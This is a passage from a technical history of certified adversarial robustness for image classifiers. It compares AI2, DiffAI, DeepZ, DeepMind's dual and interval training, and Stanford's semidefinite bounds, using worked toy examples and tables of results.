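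Given an hour for each property, Reluplex proved none of the 60 on the same network, although it found counterexamples to some. On a network with six layers of 200 units, Reluplex proved 3 and AI2 proved 57. AI2 also handled convolutional networks, which Reluplex did not support at the time. The largest had about 53,000 neurons, and AI2 needed up to an hour for each property.

These are good results for a verifier in early 2018, but brightening is a much weaker threat than the $\ell_\infty$ box. In one picture of a handwritten 8, only 84 of the 784 pixels were bright enough to change at $\delta = 0.085$, and those could only get brighter. The success rates are weak evidence of how AI2 would have done at a radius of 0.1 on every pixel, and they come from a small sample of ten images.

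In a second experiment, which came closer to certified training, Gehr and colleagues retrained one convolutional MNIST network with each of three defenses. They then measured how far an image could move in the direction of a single-step gradient attack before AI2 could no longer prove the network robust. Over 20 images, the average distance was 0.026 for the original network. Two defenses based on single-step attacks raised it only to 0.031 and 0.042, but adversarial training with PGD raised it to 0.209. For one handwritten 0, AI2 proved that the single-step attack would fail against the PGD-trained network at every strength up to 0.3, while the undefended network misclassified the attacked digit as a 9.

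The proofs cover only one line through the space of images, not a box around the image. Still, adversarial training had increased the provable distance eightfold without using a verifier. Carlini and colleagues had seen a similar effect with Reluplex on a much smaller network. The natural next question was what would happen if the verifier were used during training.

### The verifier as a loss function

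AI2 was too slow to use for training. At one minute per image, a single pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images would take six weeks. AI2 spent much of its time on joins, and because it had to process ReLUs one at a time, a graphics processor could do little to speed it up.

Mirman and colleagues' training system, DiffAI, replaced the cut-and-enclose step with formulas that treat each ReLU separately. Each formula needs only the range $[l, u]$ of the unit's input, and its output affects no other unit in the layer, so a graphics processor can handle a whole layer, and many images, at once. The formulas use only addition, multiplication, absolute values and maxima, which ordinary deep-learning software can differentiate. Mirman and colleagues call the result an "end-to-end differentiable abstract interpreter".

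The interpreter contains the same weights $w$ as the network. Where the network maps a point to scores, the interpreter $g_w$ maps a shape to a shape. The training loss for an image $x$ of class $y$ is the worst one anywhere in the final shape:

$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f_w(x'), y) \;\le\; \max_{z \,\in\, \gamma(g_w(\alpha(B_\epsilon(x))))} L(z, y).$$

When the final shape is a box, the right-hand side can be computed without a search, because the worst point combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class.

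The inequality holds for any sound domain, so a DiffAI user can swap one domain for another, or train with one and certify with another, without changing the soundness argument. Carnegie Mellon, by contrast, had derived a training loss from one particular relaxation.

### Two ways to approximate a ReLU

DiffAI's ReLU transformers differ only on undecided units, where $l < 0 < u$.

The first, *zBox*, forgets how the unit depends on everything else. It replaces the output with a fresh number that can lie anywhere between 0 and $u$:

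$$a = \frac{u}{2} + \frac{u}{2}\, e_{\text{new}}.$$

The second, *zDiag*, keeps the dependence. The true output is never below $z$ and never more than $|l|$ above it, so

$$a = z + \frac{|l|}{2} + \frac{|l|}{2}\, e_{\text{new}}.$$

On a graph of output against input, zBox gives a rectangle of height $u$, while zDiag gives a parallelogram of slope 1 with a vertical gap of $|l|$. zBox is much better for a unit that is nearly always off, with a range such as $[-3, 0.1]$, because zDiag would add an error term 3 units wide to an output that never exceeds 0.1. zDiag is better for a unit that is nearly always on. A combined rule, *zSwitch*, chooses between them for each unit by comparing $|l|$ with $u$.

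In the small network, the first hidden unit has the range $[-0.1, 0.3]$. With zBox the margin becomes

$$0.25 + 0.1e_1 + 0.1e_2 - 0.15e_3,$$

whose minimum is $-0.1$, the same as with plain intervals. With zDiag it becomes

$$0.25 + 0.2e_2 - 0.05e_3,$$

whose minimum is exactly 0. That is an improvement, but a certificate needs a positive margin, so this one fails too.

A slope between those of zBox (0) and zDiag (1) does better. Later in 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, considered every parallelogram with a slope from 0 to 1 and showed that the area is smallest at slope $u/(u-l)$. In the example, this slope is 0.75 and the margin's minimum is 0.05, the same as Carnegie Mellon's backward pass gave. The paper's verifier, DeepZ, uses this transformer. In the paper's tests, AI2 was slower and much less precise than DeepZ.

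DeepZ also accounts for rounding errors, which most of these proofs leave out because they assume exact real numbers. It rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its certificates hold for the arithmetic the computer performs.

### Boxes, zonotopes and the hybrid

The amount of computation a zonotope requires depends on the number of columns in $E$. An MNIST image starts with 784 columns, one per pixel, and every column has to go through every linear layer. Each undecided ReLU then adds another column. In a network with tens of thousands of units, this soon requires too much computation for training.

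DiffAI's compromise was the *hybrid zonotope*, which adds a private error to each number in the vector:

$$\gamma = \{\, c + b \odot \beta + E e \;:\; \beta \in [-1,1]^p,\; e \in [-1,1]^m \,\}.$$

Here $p$ is the length of the vector, $b$ holds one non-negative radius per number, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With no columns in $E$ the shape is a box, and with $b = 0$ it is an ordinary zonotope. A linear layer with weights $W$ and constants $d$ changes the three parts as follows:

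$$c' = Wc + d, \qquad b' = |W|\,b, \qquad E' = WE.$$

The middle formula is interval propagation, which takes absolute values too early, and the last one lets positive and negative contributions cancel. The new error from an undecided ReLU can go into $b$ instead of a new column. This keeps the matrix the same width throughout the network, but the analysis no longer tracks that later numbers share this error.

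The box domain, the cheapest member of the family, needs only the centre and one radius per unit.

### What the training achieved

Mirman and colleagues combined the worst-case loss with the ordinary classification loss, giving the worst-case loss a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1. They evaluated their networks on 500 test images. Their main MNIST network, ConvSuper, has 88,500 hidden units. At radius 0.1, its clean error was 1.0%, its error under PGD was 2.8%, and its certified error was 3.6%.

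The certified error of 3.6% corresponds to 18 of the 500 images tested. PGD fooled 14 of those, so a better attack could have fooled at most four more. Because the sample is small, the certified error on the full test set could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 5.6%, which makes comparisons with other groups rough. The result can't be distinguished from the 3.67% of Carnegie Mellon's best network from May 2018.

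DeepZ, from the same research group, provides a partial check. It certified 97% of the first 100 test digits at radius 0.1 for a DiffAI-trained ConvSuper network. For a smaller convolutional network with 34,688 units, it certified 97% at radius 0.1, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3.

Results on CIFAR-10 were much worse. At a radius of 0.007, slightly under 2/255, the clean error was 52.8% and the certified error 64.2%. Carnegie Mellon's single residual network had far lower clean and certified errors at a slightly larger radius.

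ETH's DiffAI trained a network with about 124,000 neurons in under five hours, while Carnegie Mellon's somewhat smaller residual network took about 28. The hardware and the number of training passes probably differed, so these times are only a rough comparison of the methods, but box training does require much less computation. The following year, *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) extended DiffAI to standard large designs such as ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100.

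### Train with the crude domain, certify with the precise one

Mirman and colleagues' most lasting finding was that training usually worked better with plain boxes than with more precise domains, whose loss is closer to the true worst case. They got the best certificates by training with boxes and then analysing the trained network with a more precise domain based on zonotopes.

Both bounds are valid, so there is no reason to certify with the looser one when the more precise analysis has to run only once per test image. DeepZ took 133 seconds per image on ConvSuper, which is acceptable for a final check but far too slow for training.

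It is harder to explain why boxes should train better. They need less computation, which helps by allowing larger networks and more passes. That cannot be the whole reason, because Singh, Laurel and colleagues report that precise domains give no better trade-off between accuracy and robustness even on small networks, where computation matters little. They attribute this to the optimisation, which becomes harder as the abstract calculation becomes more complicated. A rule like zSwitch shows how this can happen. If a small change in the weights makes $u$ exceed $|l|$, the rule switches from one shape to the other, and the loss can jump as a result. The box loss has corners but no jumps, so gradient descent can follow it more easily.

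Boxes may also be less limiting in theory than they look. Singh, Laurel and colleagues cite proofs that, if a precise verifier can certify some network, there is another network with the same accuracy for which boxes give the same certificates. Wong and Kolter's objection that intervals provide almost no information about a typical network is therefore compatible with ETH's success, since training can search for an atypical one. The proofs do not guarantee that gradient descent will find such a network or that it will be of a reasonable size. The clean error of 52.8% on CIFAR-10 suggests that gradient descent had not found one.

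Box training could also fail outright, as it did in one of Mirman and colleagues' experiments on Fashion-MNIST. A likely cause is that the bounds were too loose at the start. With random initial weights, intervals can grow so wide by the last layer that the worst-case loss gives the optimiser no useful direction. A tighter domain is more likely to provide one. When Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind used interval training a few months later, they started with a tiny radius and increased it slowly.

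## What did DeepMind's dual verification add, and when did it become a training method?

DeepMind arrived at interval training by moving from a fairly precise bound to the crudest one, the opposite direction to ETH Zurich. Dvijotham and colleagues posted its first paper, on verifying already trained networks, in March 2018. It appeared that August at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) and won the best paper award.

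Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had concentrated on one kind of statement, that no allowed change to an image alters its class. DeepMind started from a general *specification*, a linear inequality that the network's outputs must satisfy for every input in some set $S$:

$$c \cdot f(x') + d \;\le\; 0 \quad \text{for every } x' \in S .$$

Robustness against a rival class $j$ corresponds to $d = 0$ and a vector $c$ that is $+1$ for the rival, $-1$ for the correct class and zero elsewhere. The left-hand side is then the margin with its sign reversed. Other choices of $c$ and $d$ can express, for example, that a network never picks an unsafe label for inputs in a given region. In each case the verification problem is to find the largest violation, which is the largest value the left-hand side can take. The specification holds if this value is at most zero.

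### A price for every mismatch

Write $x_0$ for the input and $x_{k+1} = h_k(x_k)$ for the output of layer $k$, where a layer is either linear or an activation function. These equations make the problem hard, because they tie each layer's values to those of the layer before. A *Lagrangian relaxation* drops the equations and adds a term to the objective for each one that the solution breaks:

$$\zeta(\lambda) = \max_{x_0, \dots, x_K} \Big[\, c \cdot x_K + d + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \lambda_k \cdot \big(x_{k+1} - h_k(x_k)\big) \Big].$$

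The input still has to lie in $S$, and every later $x_k$ has to stay within a range $[l_k, u_k]$ that interval propagation can supply, but $x_k$ need not match what the network would compute from the previous layer. The multipliers $\lambda_k$ weight these mismatches in the objective. In a real run of the network there are no mismatches, so the extra terms are all zero. The maximum therefore cannot be smaller than the true violation, whether the multipliers are positive or negative.

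Without the equations, the problem falls apart into small pieces. The values $x_k$ of a middle layer appear only in $\lambda_{k-1} \cdot x_k - \lambda_k \cdot h_k(x_k)$, so each layer has its own separate maximisation. If $h_k$ is an activation function, each unit does too. With $\mu$ and $\lambda$ as the unit's two multipliers, the task is to maximise

$$\mu z - \lambda h(z) \quad \text{for } l \le z \le u .$$

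For a ReLU, the verifier only has to check $z = l$, $z = u$ and, if it lies between them, $z = 0$. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, is an older activation function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With a sigmoid, the expression is largest at one end of the range or where its slope is zero, and solving a quadratic equation finds the points of zero slope. The same method works for the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). Max-pooling passes on the largest of several numbers, so the verifier treats each number in turn as the largest, which leaves a one-dimensional search. For any other function, the verifier can cut the range into short pieces and bound the two terms separately on each.

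The remaining task is to choose multipliers that make $\zeta$ small. Because $\zeta$ is convex in the multipliers and they are unconstrained, a form of gradient descent works. The slope with respect to $\lambda_k$ is the current mismatch $x_{k+1} - h_k(x_k)$, and each step changes the multipliers so that this mismatch adds less to $\zeta$. A user can stop after any step and keep the bound reached so far. Dvijotham and colleagues also suggested applying the method to individual hidden units to narrow the ranges $[l_k, u_k]$, then recomputing the final bound with the narrower ranges.

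The small network from the first section has four multipliers, one for each of its two linear equations and one for each of its two ReLUs. If all four are zero, every layer picks its own worst values, and the margin's lower bound is $-0.1$, the same as with intervals. Now give three of them suitable values and let $-s$ be the multiplier on the linear equation of the first hidden unit. For $s$ between 0 and 1, the bound is

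$$m(x') \;\ge\; 0.2 - 0.1s - \max\big(0.1s,\; 0.3(1-s)\big).$$

This gives $-0.1$ at $s = 0$ and 0 at $s = 1$, the same results as ETH's zBox and zDiag rules. The best choice, $s = 0.75$, gives 0.05, the same as Carnegie Mellon's backward pass.

This agreement follows from Theorem 2 of the March paper, which states that for a ReLU network, the best multipliers give exactly the value of Ehlers's linear program with the same ranges. DeepMind's method therefore cannot give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation allows. Carnegie Mellon's backward pass quickly computes one feasible solution to a dual of the same linear program. DeepMind's optimisation can improve on that solution, though Salman and colleagues later found that solving the program exactly gained little. For ReLU networks, DeepMind's main addition was a convenient way to approach a known bound.

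DeepMind's dual verification mainly added generality and theory. The method applied to any feedforward network, whatever its activation functions, and to unusual input sets, such as all inputs that differ from the original in at most $k$ features. Dvijotham and colleagues also proved two results about networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, for perturbations of limited Euclidean length. If the radius is small enough, repeatedly stepping to the edge of the allowed ball in the gradient's direction finds the exact worst input. For larger radii, a semidefinite program gives an approximation whose error grows at most with the cube of the radius. They acknowledged that the assumptions behind these results were too strong for most practical networks.

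### Digits, software projects and sums

Because the method could not improve on the linear program for ReLU networks, the first experiments used MNIST networks with smooth activation functions and compared DeepMind's bound with Stanford's first semidefinite bound. Each verification problem (one image and one target class) had a time limit of 300 seconds. At radii up to 2/255, DeepMind's upper bound on the error was close to the lower bound from an attack. Stanford's bound was useful only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units.

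The comparison put Stanford's method at a disadvantage, because its bound worked well mainly on networks trained to minimise it. The radii were also small compared with the 0.1 that Stanford and Carnegie Mellon used, which is about 26/255. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledged that both groups had stronger results at large radii, but pointed out that those results depended on special training, while their own verifier worked on networks trained in any way.

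The DeepMind team supported this with adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network had only two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs each, and the team called its quality "rather poor", but they believed its certificates were the first useful ones on that data set. The 80% certified error at radius 2/255 that Carnegie Mellon improved on in May came from these certificates.

Two further tasks used specifications that had little to do with image classes. In one, a network took the daily history of a project on the code-hosting site GitHub and predicted whether the project would reach more than 40 commits (saved changes to its code) within 250 days. An adversary could alter the input features by up to 3% each day. The verifier computed which predictions the adversary could cause on each day, and a second algorithm used these results to calculate an upper limit on how often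 the prediction could flip over the whole period. Early predictions, made when the network had little information, were easy to flip.

In the other task, an attacker with a single perturbation budget for two handwritten digits tried to push the sum of the predicted digits as far as possible from the true sum. On an adversarially trained sigmoid network with two hidden layers, the verifier's upper bound on the error in the sum was close to the largest error an attack achieved.

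The March paper left the use of its bound in training to later work. The obstacle was that a verifier has to optimise the multipliers separately for each image and target class, and repeating this at every training step would take far too long.

### Learning to guess the multipliers

*Training verified learners with learned verifiers*, by Dvijotham and six colleagues at DeepMind, introduced the solution in May 2018. Similar images probably need similar multipliers, so a second network can learn to predict them. The first network, the *predictor*, classifies images. The second, the *verifier*, takes the predictor's internal values and the correct label, and outputs a multiplier for every equation. Any multipliers give a valid bound, so poor multipliers only make it looser.

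A network could also have predicted the free variables in Carnegie Mellon's dual. Carnegie Mellon's formulas already satisfy the dual's constraints and leave one free number $\alpha$ per undecided ReLU, which only has to lie between 0 and 1. The DeepMind group therefore slightly overstated the difficulty when it argued that this approach would not have worked with Carnegie Mellon's dual because a network's approximate output would break the constraints.

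Gradient descent trains both networks together on one loss:

$$(1-\kappa)\, L(f(x), y) \;+\; \kappa \log\big(1 + e^{\zeta(\lambda)}\big), \qquad \lambda = V(x, y).$$

Here $V$ is the verifier and $\kappa$ is the weight on the worst case. The second term trains the verifier to find better multipliers and the predictor to become easier to verify. (The formula printed in the paper omits the exponential. It is included here because $\zeta$ can be negative and DeepMind's next paper describes the loss in this form.) The group found it had to start with a radius of zero and raise it steadily over the first half of training.

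On MNIST at radius 0.1, DeepMind's certified error was 4.44%, compared with 5.82% for a similar network in Carnegie Mellon's ICML paper. On SVHN at radius 0.01, it was 37.56%, compared with 40.67%. DeepMind's training was also much faster, taking six minutes to match Carnegie Mellon's MNIST result and 20 minutes to reach its own best result. Carnegie Mellon's training had taken five hours on a slightly slower graphics processor. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.03, slightly under 8/255, DeepMind's certified error was 73.33% and its clean error was 51.36%.

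The most consequential experiment compared three verifier designs. The first predicted the multipliers for each layer separately. The second was more elaborate and passed information backwards through the layers and then forwards again. The third, a baseline, always output zero, which reduces the method to interval propagation. The table gives the certified error for each design, using the predicted multipliers directly and with all the weight on the worst case ($\kappa = 1$).

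| Data set | Radius | Always zero (intervals) | Layer by layer | Backwards and forwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5.00% | 4.44% | 4.72% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 45.92% | 42.93% | 41.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 72.21% | 70.79% | 71.36% |

The learned multipliers helped on all three data sets, but by less than one might expect given how loose the baseline was. On MNIST, plain intervals did better than Carnegie Mellon's published 5.82%. On CIFAR-10, plain intervals reached 72.21%, lower than DeepMind's own headline 73.33%, although the headline network had a much better clean error because its training gave half the weight to ordinary accuracy.

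Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, who also wrote the UAI paper, looked back on these results a year later in *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* (2019). They called the gap between learned multipliers and intervals "surprisingly small" and pointed to their follow-up work on intervals.

### Intervals with a careful schedule

In their October 2018 paper, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind dropped the verifier network and trained on interval bounds alone. ETH's DiffAI had already done this in its box domain, using the same formulas for moving a box through a layer. DeepMind's changes were to the training procedure. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, at a computer-vision conference in 2019.

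One change merged the last linear layer with the specification. Suppose that a hidden value $a$ lies between 0 and 1, the correct class scores $3a + 1$, and the rival scores $3a$. Bounding the two scores separately puts the correct class at 1 or more and the rival at 3 or less, which gives a lower bound of $-2$ on the margin. Subtracting the weights first shows that the margin is always 1.

Another change was to the loss. Let $\hat z$ be the worst-case scores, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. The training loss applies ordinary cross-entropy to both the real scores and these worst-case ones:

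$$(1-\kappa)\, L(z, y) + \kappa\, L(\hat z, y).$$

(Gowal and colleagues define $\kappa$ the other way round.) $\kappa$ starts at 0, which is ordinary training, and slowly rises to 0.5 or 1, whichever works better on the data set.

The most important part is the schedule for the radius. On MNIST, training runs for 2,000 steps at radius zero, increases the radius linearly over the next 10,000, and then holds it constant for the rest of the 60,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, the increase takes half the training steps. The final training radius can be larger than the one used for testing. The best MNIST network tested at radius 0.1 was trained at 0.2, and the best tested at 0.3 was trained at 0.4.

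Gowal and colleagues tested the parts of this recipe on MNIST at radius 0.4, repeating each training run ten times. Without the gradual radius, no network learned anything useful. The best accuracy was 11.35%, the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so that network probably answered "one" every time. With the gradual radius but neither of the other changes, the small network's median certified error was 30.09%. Merging the last layer lowered it to 26.21%, and adding the new loss lowered it to 24.94%. On the largest network, the two changes together lowered it only from 18.32% to 16.33%, almost entirely because of the loss.

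The schedule avoids the very wide starting ranges that probably made ETH's box training fail on Fashion-MNIST. The interval bound is exact at radius zero, and if the radius then grows slowly, the optimiser can adjust the weights to keep the ranges narrow at each stage. In a demonstration on points in the plane, the box around the network's possible outputs was far too large at the start of training and fitted much more closely after 800 steps.

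The table compares the results with those of Carnegie Mellon's method, which Gowal and colleagues retrained. They computed the certified errors for both methods with an exact solver, and used a linear program for any image the solver hadn't finished within ten minutes.

| Data set | Radius | Clean error, Carnegie Mellon | Certified error, Carnegie Mellon | Clean error, intervals | PGD error, intervals | Certified error, intervals |
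|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.01% | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 3.22% | 7.27% | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 13.52% | 26.92% | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 18.10% | 37.96% | 14.82% | 32.46% | 37.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 36.01% | 49.96% | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 71.03% | 79.21% | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |

Intervals have a very large advantage on MNIST at radius 0.3 and a large one on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but little or none at small radii. DeepMind reported an improvement from 3.67% to 2.23% on MNIST at radius 0.1, but 3.67% was Carnegie Mellon's figure, computed without an exact solver. With the same solver for both, the improvement was from 3.01% to 2.23%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Carnegie Mellon's published residual network was still the best single network, with a certified error of 46.11%.

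ETH's CIFAR-10 result looks weaker after this paper. Gowal and colleagues checked with the ETH group and learned that its radius of 0.007 applied to rescaled pixel values. On the usual scale, the radius is about 1/510, a quarter of 2/255, so the certified error of 64.2% is for a much smaller perturbation than readers would assume from the reported 0.007.

Certification still required a large loss of accuracy on colour photographs. At radius 8/255, the interval-trained network misclassified 50.51% of unaltered images, almost as many as Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassified under attack.

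Gowal and colleagues also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Its certified error at radius 1/255 was 93.87%, below the 99.9% expected from random guessing among the 1,000 classes. But its error on unperturbed images was 84.04%, compared with 48.84% after ordinary training.

### Why the loosest bound trained best

Part of the answer is that the intervals became tighter during training. On the CIFAR-10 network trained for 8/255, intervals alone gave a certified error of 68.44%, and the exact solver lowered this only to 67.96%, so a tighter bound could barely improve the result. On the network trained for 2/255, intervals gave 55.88% and the solver 49.98%, a gap of almost six percentage points. This is also the radius at which intervals had no advantage over Carnegie Mellon's method. A plausible reason is that a small radius puts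 less pressure on the weights to keep the ranges narrow.

The speed of interval training also helped. For a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with intervals, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training, and two minutes with Carnegie Mellon's method using 50 random vectors. DeepMind used the time saved to train larger networks for longer. In the experiments at radius 0.4, moving from the small network to the largest lowered the certified error from 24.94% to 16.33%, a bigger improvement than the new loss and the merged layer had produced combined. The largest network had 230,000 hidden units, and DeepMind could not get Carnegie Mellon's method to run on it. For CIFAR-10, training made 3,200 passes through the data on 32 of Google's specialised processors. A shorter run of 350 passes, with smaller batches, reached a certified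 error of 71.70% at radius 8/255, compared with 67.96% for the longer run.

But interval training also gave lower certified error at 8/255 when the networks were the same size. On the two designs Carnegie Mellon had used, its published errors were 79.25% and 83.43%, while Gowal and colleagues reached 72.93% and 72.33%. At 2/255, Carnegie Mellon's errors were lower, at 52.75% and 46.59%, compared with about 56% and 55% for intervals. DeepMind matched Carnegie Mellon there only with the larger network.

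At large radii, then, the tighter bound produced worse networks for some reason other than computing time. On MNIST at radius 0.3, Carnegie Mellon's method produced a network that misclassified 13.52% of unaltered digits, eight times as many as the interval-trained one, so it must have restricted the network more severely. Gowal and colleagues found that, in the first-layer filters of small MNIST networks, Carnegie Mellon's method had set more weights to zero than any other method. Their experiments did not explain why a tighter bound should have this effect, and later researchers took up the question.

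In a March 2019 DeepMind blog post, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues wrote that interval training, which uses loose bounds, had achieved strong results "contrary to prior belief", but they named tighter descriptions of a network's possible outputs as the next frontier. *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks*, published that August, left open whether training with tighter bounds was necessary for lower certified errors.

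## Did the four groups find the same thing?

The four groups' findings only partly matched. Carnegie Mellon, DeepMind and ETH Zurich developed versions of one relaxation, which encloses each ReLU separately in a simple shape. Stanford found a different kind of bound, but all four groups arrived at the same training plan. Working through a small network by hand shows how far the bounds agree.

### Four bounds on one network

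The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which can each vary between $-1$ and 1, so the box has radius 1 and its centre is $(0, 0)$. It has two hidden units and one margin:

$$a = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \qquad b = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = 2.5 - a - b.$$

The input is safe if $a + b$ stays below 2.5. When both units are on, $a + b = 2x_1$, which is at most 2. When only one is on, the total is that unit's value, which is also at most 2. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, so a perfect verifier would certify the input.

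Interval bounds are too loose here. The input to each unit lies between $-2$ and 2, so each output lies between 0 and 2, and the bound on the total is 4. That bound allows a margin as low as $-1.5$, so the certificate fails. The total never actually reaches 4, because $a$ reaches 2 only at $(1, 1)$ and $b$ only at $(1, -1)$.

For the triangle relaxation, both units are undecided, with $l = -2$ and $u = 2$. The top edges of the two triangles are

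$$a \le \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + 1, \qquad b \le \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 1,$$

and adding them gives $a + b \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$. The linear program reaches 3 at $x = (1, 0)$, where it sets both outputs to 1.5 although the true outputs are 1. The lowest margin is $-0.5$, so this certificate fails too.

Carnegie Mellon's backward pass starts with a weight of $-1$ on each unit. Both weights are negative, so the pass multiplies them by $u/(u-l) = 0.5$. The weights that reach the inputs are $-1$ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, where the two contributions cancel. The formula of Wong and Kolter then gives

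$$J = 2.5 - 1 - (2 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.5) = -0.5 ,$$

exactly the value of the linear program. The free numbers $\alpha$ play no part, because they apply only to undecided units with a positive weight.

DeepMind's dual needs one multiplier per linear equation once the ReLUs are substituted into the objective. Give both equations the multiplier $-s$. Each hidden unit then contributes the largest value of $\max(0, z) - sz$ for $z$ between $-2$ and 2, and the inputs contribute the largest value of $2s x_1$. For $s$ between 0 and 1 the total is

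$$a + b \;\le\; 2\max(2s,\; 2 - 2s) + 2s .$$

With the multipliers at zero, this is 4, the interval bound. At $s = \tfrac12$ it is 3, and no other choice does better.

ETH's rules lie on the same curve. The box domain and zBox give 4, the value at $s = 0$. The zDiag rule of Mirman and colleagues, which keeps each output within a band of slope 1, gives 6, the value at $s = 1$. DeepZ's slope here is $\tfrac12$, which gives 3. zDiag is much looser than zBox here, although it was tighter on the earlier small network.

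Stanford's semidefinite program bounds the slopes of $a + b$. If $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the on–off switches, the slopes are $s_a + s_b$ and $s_a - s_b$, and their absolute values add up to at most 2. The relaxation replaces the constant 1 and the two rescaled switches with vectors $\tau$, $p$ and $q$ of length 1. With the best vectors for the signs $t$, the total slope becomes

$$\tfrac12\|2\tau + p + q\| + \tfrac12\|p - q\| .$$

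Let $2\theta$ be the angle between $p$ and $q$. The length of $p + q$ is $2\cos\theta$ and the length of $p - q$ is $2\sin\theta$, so the expression is at most $1 + \cos\theta + \sin\theta$. It reaches this value when $p + q$ points along $\tau$. With real switches, $\theta$ can only be $0°$ or $90°$, so the expression is at most 2. The relaxation also allows $45°$, which gives $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$. The lowest margin is 0.09, so the input is certified.

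So only Stanford's method succeeds, but the constant 2.5 was chosen to fall between 2.41 and 3. With a constant of 3.5, the triangle relaxation would also have succeeded.

### Moving the box

If the centre of the box moves to $(-3, 0)$ and the radius stays at 1, the inputs to both units lie between $-5$ and $-1$. Both units are then off throughout the box, so $a + b$ is exactly 0. All the linear methods give 0. Stanford's term is still 2.41, because it depends only on the weights.

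| Method | Bound on $a+b$, centre (0, 0) | Lowest margin, centre (0, 0) | Bound on $a+b$, centre (−3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Intervals | 4 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Triangle linear program | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Carnegie Mellon's backward pass | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| DeepMind's dual, best multipliers | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Stanford's first semidefinite bound | 2.41 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

At radius 1 every method certifies the second input, though Stanford's does so with almost nothing to spare. At radius 1.2 both units are still always off and the true margin is still 2.5, but the semidefinite term grows to 2.90 and Stanford's certificate fails. Neither kind of bound is always tighter, as Raghunathan and colleagues noted at the time. (Stanford's second program, from November 2018, gives 2.41 on the first box and 0 on the second, because it uses each unit's range.)

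The linear methods have no fixed order of tightness either. For example, if the margin is the output of a single ReLU whose input varies between $-1$ and 1, intervals give the correct minimum of 0. The backward pass with its usual fixed $\alpha$ gives $-0.5$, because its lower bound on the ReLU allows negative outputs. Setting $\alpha = 0$ would fix this. The full linear program is never looser than intervals when both start from the same ranges, so the looseness here comes from the backward pass's fixed $\alpha$, not from the triangle relaxation.

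### Two networks with 500 hidden units

Stanford could compare the two bounds on real networks because the Carnegie Mellon researchers trained one to Stanford's design, a single hidden layer of 500 units, and supplied it. Raghunathan and colleagues report these errors for MNIST at radius 0.1:

| Network trained on | PGD error | Certified error, Stanford's bound | Certified error, linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
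| Stanford's bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Carnegie Mellon's linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound is useful on its own network but guarantees almost nothing on the other. It is hard to call either method better overall. Carnegie Mellon's network had the better guarantee, but PGD did more damage to it. Wong and Kolter note that on networks this small, their method also gave a higher error on unaltered images.

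The 99% and 93% figures are very poor measures of how robust the networks were. Stanford's second program later gave both networks a certified error of about 20%, so nearly all of the excess came from loose bounds.

The toy example suggests why each network could be certified only by the bound it was trained on, although neither group tested this explanation directly. The linear bound adds a separate penalty for every undecided ReLU, and nothing in Stanford's training discourages them. That training sets the weights so that the units' contributions to each pixel's slope largely cancel, whichever units are on. The linear bound misses much of this cancellation because it relaxes each unit separately.

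With two units the difference is only 3 against 2.41, but it grows quickly. Take four inputs between $-1$ and 1, and four units that receive

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4, \quad x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4, \quad x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4, \quad x_1 - x_2 - x_3 + x_4 .$$

The largest total output is 6, at $(1, 1, 1, -1)$. Stanford's bound is exactly 6, while the triangle bound is 10 and the interval bound is 16. If the same pattern continues to 16 inputs and 16 units, the true maximum is 40. Stanford's bound is again exact, while the triangle bound is 136 and the interval bound is 256. A trained network isn't this regular, but with 500 units the linear bound could easily become vacuous.

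Carnegie Mellon's network is probably the opposite, since its training loss falls when fewer ReLUs are undecided. In their convolutional MNIST network, Wong and Kolter found that more than half of the first-layer units were always off for an average digit, and relatively few were undecided. The units that are off can differ from digit to digit, but Stanford's bound doesn't depend on the digit, so it has to allow for all 500 units switching in the worst combination, as it did with the box around $(-3, 0)$.

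Both groups called the bounds complementary and proposed combining them. The simplest combination, counting a digit as certified if either bound certifies it, would not have helped much, because the linear bound certified only about 1% of the digits on Stanford's network and Stanford's bound certified only about 7% on Carnegie Mellon's.

### One plan, four starting points

The groups shared a way to turn a bound into a defense. They replaced the set of things the network might do with a larger set that is easier to handle, and computed the worst loss over it. If that loss has a gradient with respect to the weights, the network can be trained to minimise it. Gowal and colleagues later described most of the field as minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

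In DeepMind's first paper, Dvijotham and colleagues did not apply their method to training, but they suggested that one could optimise the weights and the multipliers together, as the Stanford group had already done with its own dual variables.

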